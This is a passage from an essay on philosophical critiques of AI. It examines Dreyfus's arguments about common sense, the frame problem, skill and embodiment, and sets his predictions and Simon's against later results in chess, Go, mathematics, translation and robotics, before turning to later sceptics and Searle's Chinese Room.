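Dreyfus saw that a programmer could stop the regress of rules by making the machine respond directly to basic facts that need no interpretation. This requires the *ontological assumption*, that everything relevant to intelligent behaviour consists of independent facts which mean the same in every situation. Minsky had estimated that a machine would need about 100,000 such facts to behave sensibly in ordinary situations and a million for great intelligence, and he invited doubters to multiply by ten. Dreyfus took his counterexample from McCarthy, who had used "being at home" as a simple fact for a program to store. A man in his back garden is at home although he is outside his house, and a man standing in a house he has bought but not yet furnished may not be at home. If the ontological assumption is false, nobody can finish the list of facts, because what counts as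 a fact depends on what people are doing.

In making this argument, Dreyfus gave up part of his 1965 position. He now wrote that Bar-Hillel had claimed too much by appealing to an infinity of facts, since a machine could derive new facts from old ones and might one day find the relevant ones through techniques such as hash coding. Papert had made much the same point against Dreyfus. Dreyfus still claimed that a situation determines which facts matter. "The box is in the pen", whispered in a James Bond film, may well refer to a writing pen. The example shows that almost any fact might affect the meaning of a sentence. It does not show that situations are something other than facts, because a program could store the fact that it is dealing with a spy film and adjust its estimates.

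Dreyfus admitted that a computer could in principle simulate a brain, but he argued that a full physical simulation might be impossible. He cited Hans Bremermann's calculation that no system can process more than 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> bits per second for each gram of its mass. But that limit is extremely high, at 2 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second for a one-kilogram computer. Dreyfus later put the number of adjustable connections in the brain at about 10<sup>14</sup>. A simulation that used a million bits per second for each connection would need 10<sup>20</sup> bits per second, less than a billionth of a billionth of the limit. Simulating every molecule would take far more, but nobody had shown that intelligence depends on that much detail.

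Refuting all four assumptions would not prove that AI must fail. In a letter answering a review by the philosopher Bernard Williams, Dreyfus agreed that a list of failures did not prove intelligent machines impossible. He thought it was up to the optimists to show how a program could represent the human context or do without it.

### Jack's kite and the frame problem

The difficulty of giving a program common-sense knowledge became a central concern of AI research in the 1970s. Dreyfus (1998), in *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, explained it with a children's story that the AI researcher Eugene Charniak had studied. Penny and Janet go to a shop to get presents for Jack's birthday. Janet decides to buy a kite, but Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and "will make you take it back". A four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite, although the last kite mentioned is the one Jack has.

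Minsky had proposed storing such knowledge in *frames*, which are descriptions of typical situations with slots for the details. A birthday-party frame might record that guests bring presents, usually bought in shops. A program could then work out that the kite is a present for Jack. To interpret "it", the program also needs to know that people do not want two of the same thing. This rule is not specific to birthdays, so it is unclear which frame should contain it. The rule also has exceptions, such as banknotes, marbles and biscuits, and some of those have exceptions of their own, since a child can have too many marbles.

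The *frame problem*, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is the problem of how a program can determine which facts an action leaves unchanged. It does not concern Minsky's frames. Suppose that Janet buys the kite anyway. A program given only the changes that buying causes can conclude that Janet now owns the kite, but not that the kite is still red or that it is still Jack's birthday. A programmer could state separately each fact that each kind of action leaves unchanged, but with 1,000 facts and 100 kinds of action that could take nearly 100,000 statements.

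A simpler rule is that everything stays the same unless the program can infer that it has changed. If the program has only been given the fact that carrying a bag changes the bag's location, it will infer under this rule that the kite inside is still in the shop. The programmer must add that the contents of a bag move with it, and then that they may not if the bag has a hole. This kind of reasoning is called *non-monotonic* because new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, which extra premises never do in ordinary logic.

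Philosophers often use "frame problem" more broadly, for the problem of knowing which beliefs to reconsider when something happens. When Janet hears that Jack has a kite, she should rethink her present for him, but she has no reason to rethink the way to his house. Dreyfus was mainly interested in this broader problem of relevance.

McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, agreed that the common-sense problem was unsolved but pointed out that this did not make it unsolvable. Researchers had formulated it in the 1950s and had begun to formalise non-monotonic reasoning only in the late 1970s, and science often takes a long time. He added that he had expected AI to be difficult since he proposed programs with common sense in 1958. This is a good answer to an argument from delay, though it gives no positive reason to expect a solution. In his contribution to *What Computers Still Can't Do: five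 reviews and a response* (1996), in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy again defended using logic to represent common sense and questioned whether Dreyfus knew enough recent work to judge that progress had stopped.

### Cyc and the cost of more facts

Douglas Lenat agreed with Dreyfus that AI had stalled for lack of common sense, and set out to supply it by hand. In 1984 he began Cyc, a ten-year project at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an American research company. His team entered knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because readers already have it, for example that George Bush wears underwear and that when Bush is in Washington, so is his left foot. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually understand books and articles and learn from them, and he gave the project a 60 per cent chance of success.

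If a program with enough facts could read as people do, Dreyfus would be wrong about common sense. Lenat collected examples that show how much knowledge this would take. In "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it", "it" means the dog. If the second sentence is instead "She smashed it" or "She pressed her nose up against it", "it" means the window. Dreyfus thought that readers understand such sentences by imagining what they would feel and do in Mary's place, without consulting facts about dogs and windows.

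Dreyfus also argued that Lenat's method would make relevance harder to settle as Cyc grew. To find the facts that bear on a situation, a program would have to classify the situation, search for facts that could matter in situations of that type, and then deduce which of them actually do. Every added fact lengthens the search. People, by contrast, seem to remember what is relevant more easily the more they know about someone. Lenat accepted that searches slow down as knowledge accumulates, and his remedy was "meta-knowledge", or knowledge about which knowledge to use. Dreyfus answered that this would only add more facts and rules to search.

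That answer is too hasty, because knowing how facts are organised can greatly shorten a search, as in Papert's example of the telephone directory. But the program must still know what to look under, and Dreyfus had a better example of this problem.

Dreyfus considered a baseball manager who consults a computer and sends in batter B to replace batter A. B hits a home run, but the team's owner complains that B has the lower batting average. The manager replies that B has the higher average in day games, and this was a day game. The owner points out that B does worse against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher was left-handed. All the figures are correct, and adding more of them only prolongs the argument. Dreyfus concluded that the manager needs experience to see what kind of situation this is.

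Part of the difficulty is statistical, because ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, and a batter with 500 turns at bat will have no record in more than half of them. Dreyfus made a similar objection to a learning procedure by the AI researchers David Chapman and Leslie Kaelbling, which kept statistics on whether each feature of a situation affected the best action. He argued that a feature may matter only in combination with others, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. But a program can estimate the separate effect of each condition and add them up, which takes ten estimates instead of 1,024. It will miss some interactions between conditions, as human managers presumably do.

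According to Brey, by 2001 the completed Cyc database was on sale for uses such as searching other databases and improving machine translation, but people no longer expected it to solve the main problems of understanding language. This counts against Lenat's plan but gives weaker support to Dreyfus's explanation, because Cyc could have fallen short by having too few facts, or badly organised ones, even if facts were the right material.

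### From rules to skill

Dreyfus suspected that theories and lists of features were the wrong material for building common sense. He cited the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu's study of a society in which people return gifts. Giving back an identical object at once amounts to a refusal, so the return gift must be different and must come later. Members of the society know how long to wait and what to give without working it out from a list of features of gifts. Dreyfus thought that physical common sense was similar. In his view, children who play with water for years learn to handle thousands of typical cases without forming a theory of water.

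Stuart Dreyfus's five-stage account of skill was meant to answer critics who could reply that know-how is also made of rules, which people apply without noticing. The brothers illustrated the stages with driving and chess.

1. A *novice* follows strict rules about features that anyone can identify. The driver changes gear when the speedometer reads 10, and the chess player exchanges pieces whenever the point count favours it.
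2. An *advanced beginner* also uses signs that take experience to recognise, such as the sound of a straining engine or a cramped pawn structure.
3. A *competent* performer chooses a goal and attends to what matters for it. A player attacking the enemy king can ignore losses on the other side of the board. The performer now feels responsible for the result.
4. A *proficient* performer sees at once what matters, for instance that this is the moment to attack, but still has to work out how.
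5. An *expert* usually sees what to do as well, without reasoning.

If this is right, programmers who ask experts for their rules will get the rules of a beginner. The brothers therefore expected little from *expert systems*, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. Dreyfus accepted that some, such as MYCIN, which diagnosed blood diseases, worked in narrow fields that need no common sense. He also cited a team at Rockefeller University and Cornell University Medical College that gave up after years of trying to write a program to diagnose such diseases. The team reported that experienced physicians recognise patterns but cannot say in detail how they do it. This is evidence against collecting rules by interview, but a program that learned from patients' records would not need physicians to explain how they recognise patterns.

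The evidence for the stages was largely descriptions of what skilled performance is like. Dreyfus added that chess grandmasters recognise thousands of patterns and can play good chess while doing a mathematical task that occupies their reasoning. This suggests that they do not need conscious calculation to find a good move, though Dreyfus noted that they normally check the move before playing it. The chess evidence reveals little about what happens unconsciously. McCarthy made this objection to the brothers' claim that people recognise similar patterns directly, without comparing features. People can observe only a small part of what their brains do, so there may be intermediate steps that they do not notice. The comparison with training wheels has the same weakness, because it shows that experts could have stopped following their old rules, but not that they have.

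The brothers also had no alternative mechanism in 1986. Newell and Simon regarded the lack of specific rival hypotheses as the main evidence that intelligence works by manipulating symbols. *Mind over Machine* suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations and match new situations against them as wholes. McCarthy objected that the brothers had not described how this worked, and that the brain would have to match the parts of a situation as well as the whole. Dreyfus later called the hologram idea "somewhat vague and implausible".

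Even if Dreyfus's account of human expertise is correct, it does not limit what machines that work differently can do. Dreyfus had come to believe that rule-based programs could not reach expert level. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, which Brey considers an apparent refutation. But Brey doubts that Deep Blue's method would work in medicine or economics, where nobody can list the possible moves.

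### A body and needs of its own

Oettinger, whose gloomy view of translation Dreyfus had cited in 1965, wrote the preface to the 1972 book. He said the book concluded that computers were limited "not so much by being mindless, as by having no body". Dreyfus argued that recognising a chair, for example, involves understanding how human bodies bend, that people get tired, and what furniture is for. He thought these things were no easier to turn into separate facts than the chair was. People's bodies also give them a sense of what is near, inside or out of reach, which they use to understand why Mary pressed her nose against the window.

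Needs matter because they determine what the problem is. In Brey's example, a driver has locked the car keys inside the car. The goal might be to get the keys out, unless a friend can bring a spare set. If the driver mainly needs to get home, a taxi may do. A programmer who tells a machine to recover the keys has already made the most important decision, which is what problem to solve.

Dreyfus found the same gap in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. He was impressed by a backgammon program that had played hundreds of thousands of games against itself and reached the level of a good human tournament player. But the rules of backgammon determine who has won. For everyday life, a programmer would have to write a rule specifying how satisfying each action is in each situation. He argued that people have no such rule because they sense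 directly, through their needs and emotions, whether they are acting appropriately.

Brey finds the claim about the body unclear. If it means intelligence is spread through the whole body, it may be true of skills such as catching a ball, but people who are paralysed or lose limbs can still reason abstractly. If it means intelligence can develop only with the help of a body, it is more plausible, since children first use words and numbers for things they can see and handle. Even then, it would be a claim only about how humans develop.

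Lenat's side pointed to Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, yet she acquired common sense from books that other people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings, social skills and a body that moved through the world, and might have used them to imagine what the books described. Her case shows that a person can acquire common sense with much less experience of seeing and handling things than most people have, though Dreyfus is right that it does not show that a computer could learn in the same way. The sociologist Harry Collins drew a similar lesson in *Embedded or embodied?* (1996), which accepted Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but put more weight on belonging to a society that shares a language than on the individual's body.

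Dreyfus allowed that an artificial agent might meet his conditions. He wrote in 1972 that he saw no reason in principle why people could not build one with a body, provided its components were sufficiently like those of a human being.

### Neural networks and programs inspired by Heidegger

Neural networks gave the brothers the mechanism they had lacked. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt trained simple networks, called *perceptrons*, to sort patterns. Minsky and Papert published a mathematical critique in 1969, and funding for the work largely disappeared. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1988) pointed out in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that the critique applied only to networks with a single layer of adjustable connections. By then, networks with more layers had revived the field.

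The brothers welcomed the revival because a network can learn to respond to situations without anyone giving it a theory of them. NETtalk, for example, learned to read English aloud. It received seven letters at a time, with the correct pronunciation of the middle one, and adjusted its connections to reduce its errors. At first it produced noise, but after many hours of training, listeners could easily understand it. Researchers who trained it from different random starting points found no consistent set of features in its inner units. Dreyfus took this as evidence that a system can have a skill without having extracted a theory from its examples.

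In 1988 the brothers also offered a more general argument. They reasoned that because further training changes what a network's units respond to, the units cannot have found the fixed features of the subject. Dreyfus withdrew this argument in 1992. A network that still needs correcting may not have found the right features yet.

These networks usually ran as simulations on ordinary digital computers. Dreyfus held that a computer running one was not a physical symbol system in Newell and Simon's sense, so his objections to symbolic AI did not apply to it. He no longer saw discrete hardware as the obstacle.

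Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus doubted that a network would generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits more than one pattern. After 2, 4, 8, the next number could be 16, if each number is double the last, or 14, if the gaps grow by two. Most people share a sense of which continuation is reasonable, but a network might not share it. Hubert Dreyfus illustrated this with a story about a network that the US Army had trained to spot tanks among trees. The network did well, but researchers then discovered that all the pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy one, so it had learned to detect shadows. He gave no source for the story, and it is best read as an illustration.

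A designer can restrict the patterns a network can learn, but the Dreyfus brothers objected that the good judgement then belongs to the designer and will not carry over to other contexts. They suggested that a network might need the size and structure of a human brain, along with a humanlike body, needs and emotions, to share people's sense of what is reasonable. They concluded that neural networks might be getting "a deserved chance to fail". They forecast difficulty but did not identify a limit in principle. They also did not consider how far a very large number of examples might make up for the missing body by ruling out most of the patterns that people would find unreasonable.

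At MIT, Philip Agre and David Chapman tried to build programs directly on Heidegger's ideas. Their programs played computer games without keeping an internal map of the world. They represented things by their role in the current activity, such as "the cup I am drinking from", and reacted to what was in front of them. In 1992 Dreyfus called this work original and important, but he complained that the programmers had still decided in advance which features could be relevant.

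Dreyfus extended the criticism in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), which also covered Rodney Brooks's robots. The robots responded directly to their sensors, but only to fixed features of their surroundings, so Dreyfus thought Brooks had avoided the frame problem without solving it. He found more promise in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how brains learn what is significant. Even so, he concluded that a program would need a detailed model of a body very like a human one, with human needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background. That follows only if a system must share people's needs to learn what matters to them, and the case of Madeleine does not settle how much must be shared.

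## How Dreyfus's and Simon's predictions turned out

In 1965 Dreyfus hoped that AI researchers would meet in November 1967, ten years after Simon's banquet speech, to compare Simon's forecasts with the results. Dreyfus noted in his 1972 book that no such meeting had taken place. In November 1967 no computer was close to winning the chess championship or had discovered an important theorem. Computers have since done most of what Simon forecast, decades later than he predicted, and much that Dreyfus thought no digital computer would do.

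| Task | What Simon or Dreyfus expected | What happened | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Simon: a computer champion by 1967. Dreyfus: limited success | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 | Very fast search, with largely hand-written rules for scoring positions |
| Go | Dreyfus: limited success | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016 | Trained neural networks combined with search |
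| Proving theorems | Simon: an important new theorem by 1967. Dreyfus: success in elementary logic, limited success in harder fields | A program settled an old question in algebra in 1996, and AI systems proved famous conjectures in 2026 | Hand-written search in 1996, trained models in 2026 |
| Translation | Dreyfus: success only word by word | Fluent translation of ordinary text from about 2016 | Trained neural networks |
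| Varied and distorted patterns | Dreyfus: failure | Programs matched people at labelling photographs by 2015 | Trained neural networks |
| Riddles and everyday language | Dreyfus: failure | A computer won a television quiz in 2011, and a language model passed a short Turing test in 2025 | A mixture of methods in 2011, a trained neural network in 2025 |
| Bodily skill | Dreyfus: a robot would need a body and needs much like ours | Driverless taxis in the 2020s, and robots that could tidy unfamiliar homes, unreliably, in 2025 | Mostly trained neural networks |
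| Music | Simon: work that critics valued, by 1967 | Imitations of Bach that some listeners took for the real thing, in the 1990s | Recombining fragments of existing pieces |
| Psychology | Simon: most theories would be programs, or statements about programs, by 1967 | This has not happened | None |

Dreyfus attached no dates to his expectations. Most of those in the table come from his 1965 classification of intelligent activities, and the one about bodies comes from his later work.

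### Chess and Go

The MIT program that beat Dreyfus was called Mac Hack. *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*, an online collection of its games, records that he played White in 1967 and lost in 37 moves. Its author, Richard Greenblatt, had given the program rules of thumb for choosing which moves to examine. In 1965 Dreyfus had written that all such rules either threw away some good moves or left too many to search. Mac Hack's rules did throw away good moves, but the program still beat him, and it later became the first to play in a human tournament and earn an official rating.

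Some accounts of this game misreport what Dreyfus had predicted. *MacHack Attack*, an article on a chess website, says he claimed in 1965 that no program could beat a ten-year-old, and CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study technology, gives a similar account. The 1965 paper makes no such prediction. It correctly reports that a ten-year-old beat one program in 1960. In an interview quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Mac Hack*, Greenblatt remembered Dreyfus saying something like "computers will never be any good for chess", but he also remembered that Dreyfus was not a strong player, so the defeat reveals little about whether a computer could play master chess. It does show that computer chess began to progress again almost as soon as Dreyfus had described it as stagnant.

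Dreyfus's statements about the future of chess are hard to interpret. He claimed that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot", because any rule for skipping moves will sometimes skip the winning one. On the next page he called this only a practical objection. A few pages later he argued that attempts to refine a program's judgement would eventually become circular, and that the limit would then be one of principle.

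In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. This was close enough to what Simon meant, though the title was not at stake and his deadline had passed thirty years earlier. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, whereas Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 before making a move. Dreyfus was right that people don't play by counting out enormous numbers of moves. But he also thought that a machine could not get very far without the human ability to zero in on the promising part of the board, and Deep Blue showed that a machine could do so by examining positions fast enough.

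Go is much harder than chess to play by searching through possible moves. A Go player has about 250 legal moves, so looking four turns ahead produces about 3.9 billion lines of play, compared with 810,000 in chess. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. It searched through moves suggested by one neural network and used another to estimate who was winning. The networks learned from human games and from games the program played against itself. AlphaGo Zero, a version from the following year, learned only from playing itself.

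Dreyfus had classified the right procedure for chess and go as "global intuition and detailed counting out". That is a fair description of AlphaGo, if a network's suggestions count as intuition. Wollowski (2024) makes this case for AlphaZero, which learned chess in the same way, in a set of university lecture slides titled *Alchemy and AI*. AlphaZero's network takes in the whole board and returns a list of moves to consider, which looks a lot like zeroing in. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, far fewer than Deep Blue, but Wollowski points out that this is still several orders of magnitude more than a human expert considers.

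### Theorems, music and psychology

People declared too early that Simon's theorem forecast had come true. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote that Gelernter's geometry program had found a new proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, one that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that Pappus had published the proof in about 300 AD.

A better candidate arrived in 1996, when a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture after searching for about eight days. The conjecture, which dates from the 1930s, says that a certain short list of equations is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Mathematicians had tried and failed to find a proof, so the theorem was certainly new, though its importance is debatable.

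In 2026, AI systems settled several major open problems in mathematics. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, described an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October with a version that a computer can check. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Sophie Huiberts (November 2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, reported AI solutions to what she considers the two big open problems in optimisation. On 4 December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar (December 2026) reported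 in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

Simon was therefore right that computers would prove important theorems, but wrong by decades about when. He was also wrong about how, writing with Newell and Shaw in 1958 that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would be needed. McCune's program arguably descended from those programs, but the systems of 2026 were trained models of a kind that did not exist in 1958.

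Dreyfus had expected only limited success in the harder parts of mathematics, because he thought a person would have to find the essential structure of a problem before a machine could work out the details. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. This almost reverses the division of labour that Dreyfus recommended. It also makes out of date a remark by Wollowski, who in May 2024 named problem solving as the one area in Dreyfus's survey where neural networks did not outperform people.

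Simon's forecast about music depended on what critics would accept. In the 1990s David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence wrote pieces in the style of Bach that some audiences took for his own, but critics never agreed on their worth. Dreyfus left music out when he reviewed Simon's predictions in 1972. In psychology, many researchers now build computer models of the mind, but most theories are still neither programs nor statements about programs.

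### Language and patterns

In his classification of activities, Dreyfus listed the kind of program suited to each type. For non-formal activities, such as translation, he wrote "None", which was his boldest forecast and the one that has fared worst.

Dreyfus came close to naming the method that worked for translation. He wrote that the only way to make a computer translate a natural language was "to program it to learn about the world". Two pages later he ruled this out, arguing that learning a language already requires the human abilities that computers lack. In 2016 Google moved its translation service to neural networks, which adjusted their connections by training on enormous numbers of translated sentences, without being given a definition of "pen" or a rule about playpens. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025)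 lists translation among the everyday tasks for which people now widely use language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text.

Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen is no longer a good test because it is famous, and models may have been trained on discussions of it. A fairer test is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. It consists of pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and the same sentence ending in "small". The program has to identify what "it" refers to, and the answer changes with the last word. Like Bar-Hillel's example, this requires knowledge of relative sizes. Vid Kocijan and colleagues (2023), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, reported that several systems had exceeded 90 per cent accuracy by 2019.

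Some of those systems may have exploited accidental clues in the wording. Researchers therefore built a much larger set, WinoGrande, and filtered out questions that a program could answer from simple word associations. People score about 94 per cent on it, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent in 2023. Models have improved much since then. High scores on such tests refute Bar-Hillel's claim that no imaginable program could use this sort of knowledge to settle the meaning of a word, though they don't prove that a program has all the common sense of a four-year-old.

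Progress on riddles was more gradual. In 2011 IBM's Watson, which combined statistical methods with hand-written components, beat two champions of *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show whose clues are full of puns and allusions. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of Turing's test in which each judge held two five-minute typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and had to identify the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was prompted to adopt a persona. Five minutes is short, and a persona is a kind of trick, but Dreyfus expected programs to fail at much simpler uses of language.

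The turning point in pattern recognition was a yearly contest in labelling photographs. In 2015 a network from Microsoft failed to include the correct label among its five guesses for 3.6 per cent of the pictures. A researcher who had trained himself on the task missed about 5 per cent. Dreyfus had said that people recognise patterns without working through a list of traits. Wollowski notes that such networks don't use a list either, and that they cope with skewed, incomplete and noisy patterns. He infers from their success that they must have learned to tell essential features from inessential ones.

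In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed neural networks a picture of a cat with elephant skin in place of fur, and the networks tended to label it an elephant. People went by the shape and called it a cat. A network can evidently do very well on ordinary photographs by relying on features, such as texture, that a person would consider inessential, and then fail when those features no longer match the object. Dreyfus was wrong that digital computers could not recognise varied patterns, but he had a point that recognising them well is different from recognising them as people do.

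### Bodily skill

In 1972 Dreyfus remarked that nobody expected an artificially intelligent robot to be able to "get across a busy street". Researchers then aimed only at tasks that seemed not to need a body. By April 2025 Waymo was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in driverless cars, which had to get across busy streets. The cars combine trained networks with detailed maps and many sensors. They have nothing like a human body and no needs of their own, so they count against the view that a machine must have a body and needs like ours to cope with an open-ended physical setting. However, they operate only in areas that the company has chosen and prepared for.

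Housework is a harder test because objects differ so much from home to home. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot running its model π0.5 could put away dishes and make beds in homes that were new to it. The model had learned from data collected by robots in many other homes, and from images and text from the web. The robot sometimes failed, and the company did not suggest that it was as good as a person. People kept a clear lead in physical skill for longer than in any other activity Dreyfus discussed.

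### Right about rules, wrong about computers

Oettinger wrote in the preface to Dreyfus's 1972 book that new evidence, from AI or another science, might confirm or destroy the book's position. Such evidence now exists, but people still disagree about whether it confirmed or destroyed that position.

Those who say Dreyfus was right point to the last column of the table. Apart from chess, most of the big successes came from trained networks, and he had said that hand-written rules would not produce them. Wollowski goes through the 1965 requirements one at a time and finds that modern networks meet them. These requirements include using context, tolerating ambiguity and judging a case by its closeness to a typical example. Several of Dreyfus's sentences fit this reading. He recommended research on machines capable of "global and indeterminate forms of information processing". He wrote that only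 experiment could determine how far faster machines and better programs would push back the frontier. In the middle of the paper, he granted that nothing he had argued "thus far" suggested that digital computers could not process human information in their own way.

Those who say that Dreyfus was wrong point out that the networks run on digital computers, and they too can quote him in support. He wrote that there was a boundary to progress in AI, "near or far off". He also wrote of machines that could manage everyday, non-formal tasks, "We contend that such machines could not be digital computers". In his conclusion he placed his hopes in "non-digital automata", and only in the long run.

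The second reading clearly fits the 1965 paper better. The words "thus far" matter because Dreyfus makes the concession just before he argues for a limit on digital computers. A defender also can't say that a neural network is the "entirely different" sort of computer he was waiting for, because a network running on an ordinary processor is a long series of definite operations on definite numbers, which is what he thought could not cope with ambiguity.

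Dreyfus's view of neural networks in 1965 is less clear. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, reads his doubts as covering Rosenblatt's perceptron, because Dreyfus expected little progress on non-formal tasks until a new type of computer appeared. But the bibliography of Dreyfus's 1965 paper lists nothing by Rosenblatt, and Dreyfus might have seen the perceptron as a step towards that new type. He and his brother defended networks in the 1980s, and by then he had dropped his argument from discrete hardware. The record supports his later criticism of programs built from explicit facts and rules much better than it supports his earlier arguments.

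Even the narrower claim needs qualification. Deep Blue relied on hand-written rules. Forty years of trying had not made rules work for language, and trained networks then succeeded, but this does not prove that rules could never have worked.

### The 2014 verdict

In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues called Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient", although they classed him as an intelligent outsider with no particular expertise in AI, whom a sensible reader in 1965 would have had good reason to ignore. They judged that he was often right for the right reasons, particularly about ambiguity and about the cycle of early success, lofty claims and disappointment. They thought his main mistake was to push his conclusions to extremes. Dreyfus later said that he had never claimed AI's achievements were impossible. Armstrong and colleagues were right to dismiss this as reinterpretation after the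 fact, given what he had written about digital computers.

As evidence that Dreyfus had gone too far, Armstrong and colleagues listed what digital computers could do in 2014: beat everyone at chess, win at *Jeopardy!* and translate most passages "to at least an understandable level". Machine translation is now far better than that, and the list predates AlphaGo. They also wrote that the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal had not been completed "even today". Those tasks included getting machines to use language and to solve kinds of problems then reserved for people, both of which machines now do.

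Armstrong and colleagues gave Dreyfus credit for claiming that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language. He was right that this would be difficult, but wrong that computers could not do it. Armstrong and colleagues also credited him with seeing that decent chess computers were a long way off, which is generous, given that Mac Hack beat him two years later.

### Those who still hold that there is a limit

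Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith defend the most sweeping limit on AI in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that would run on a computer. They conclude that a machine with general intelligence equal to ours is impossible.

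Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that no one can model a brain accurately, their conclusion follows only if a machine has to model the brain to match what it does. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without containing a model of his brain. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that chess, unlike conversation, is a closed world. In 2019 they argued that machine learning, though it worked for translation, could not be extended to human dialogue in its full generality. A program would count against that claim if it could hold its own in conversation for months, with people who knew it well, on subjects that nobody had chosen in advance. The five-minute test of 2025 is only a small step in that direction.

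Critics in Dreyfus's philosophical tradition have turned to language models. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) start from Heidegger's account of how people understand things through time, mood and practical concern. They criticize the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, which interprets each word by weighing its relations to the other words. They argue that because it relates words only to other words and must always produce another one, it will inevitably "hallucinate", or produce fluent falsehoods. In their view, more data and larger models can hide this problem but never fix it.

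To their credit, they make a specific prediction, that a model will scramble the order of events, break a melancholy mood with trivia and misuse everyday objects. They give seven examples from GPT-4. In one, it was told that a flashlight was in the drawer and the batteries were on the shelf, but it placed the flashlight on the shelf. However, each example is a single reply from a model released in 2023. The prediction would be wrong if networks without outside aids kept track of time, mood and objects as reliably as people do.

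Ackermann and Emanuilov admit that newer models are less likely to say that Aristotle learned from Galileo, but they attribute such improvements to "scaffolding", a term they use for both looking facts up and further training. Looking facts up is an outside aid, but further training changes the connections of the network itself, so if it removes an error, the network no longer makes it.

Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that a transformer cannot decline to answer has a similar weakness. A transformer has to produce a next word, but the words it produces can be "I don't know". They themselves write that current training penalises refusals, which implies that a network can produce them.

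Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that language models routinely pass the Turing test, but deny that the models form beliefs or any picture of the world. They describe a model's output as a walk on a graph, in which each step from word to word follows a learned probability. Some of their evidence concerns behaviour. A model reading a transcript may miss sarcasm, or take "say that again and see what happens" for a neutral remark, while a person would hear the threat in the speaker's voice. This comparison is unfair because the person hears the voice and the model has only the words, so a proper test would give both the transcript.

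Their main claim is about what happens inside the model, so good output could not refute it. The picture of a walk does not show whether it is true either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible sequences of twenty words, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No network can store a separate probability for what follows each sequence, so it has to calculate the probabilities from something more compact, which might include a model of the things the words describe.

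Researchers can look for an internal representation of the world in a network. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found that its internal activity encoded which squares held which pieces. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's choice of moves changed to suit the new position. Othello is much simpler than the everyday world, but the same result for ordinary objects and events, in a model trained on ordinary text, would count directly against the claim that language models only track which words follow which.

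## Searle's Chinese Room and success without understanding

In 1980 no computer could hold a sensible conversation for long. Searle supposed that one could do it perfectly, and argued that it would still not understand a word. His scepticism was very different from that of Dreyfus, his Berkeley colleague, who argued about what computers could do.

Searle used the name "strong AI" for his target, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that the program explains how people understand them. He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats the computer only as a useful tool for studying the mind. Strong AI applies to anything that runs the right program. Searle (1984), in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, pointed out that if strong AI were true, even a computer built from old beer cans and powered by windmills would have to have thoughts and feelings when it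 ran that program. A single case of something that runs the program without understanding would therefore refute strong AI.

### Inside the room

Searle took his example from Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers infer that he didn't eat the hamburger. Schank's program could also answer that he didn't eat it, because it had a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

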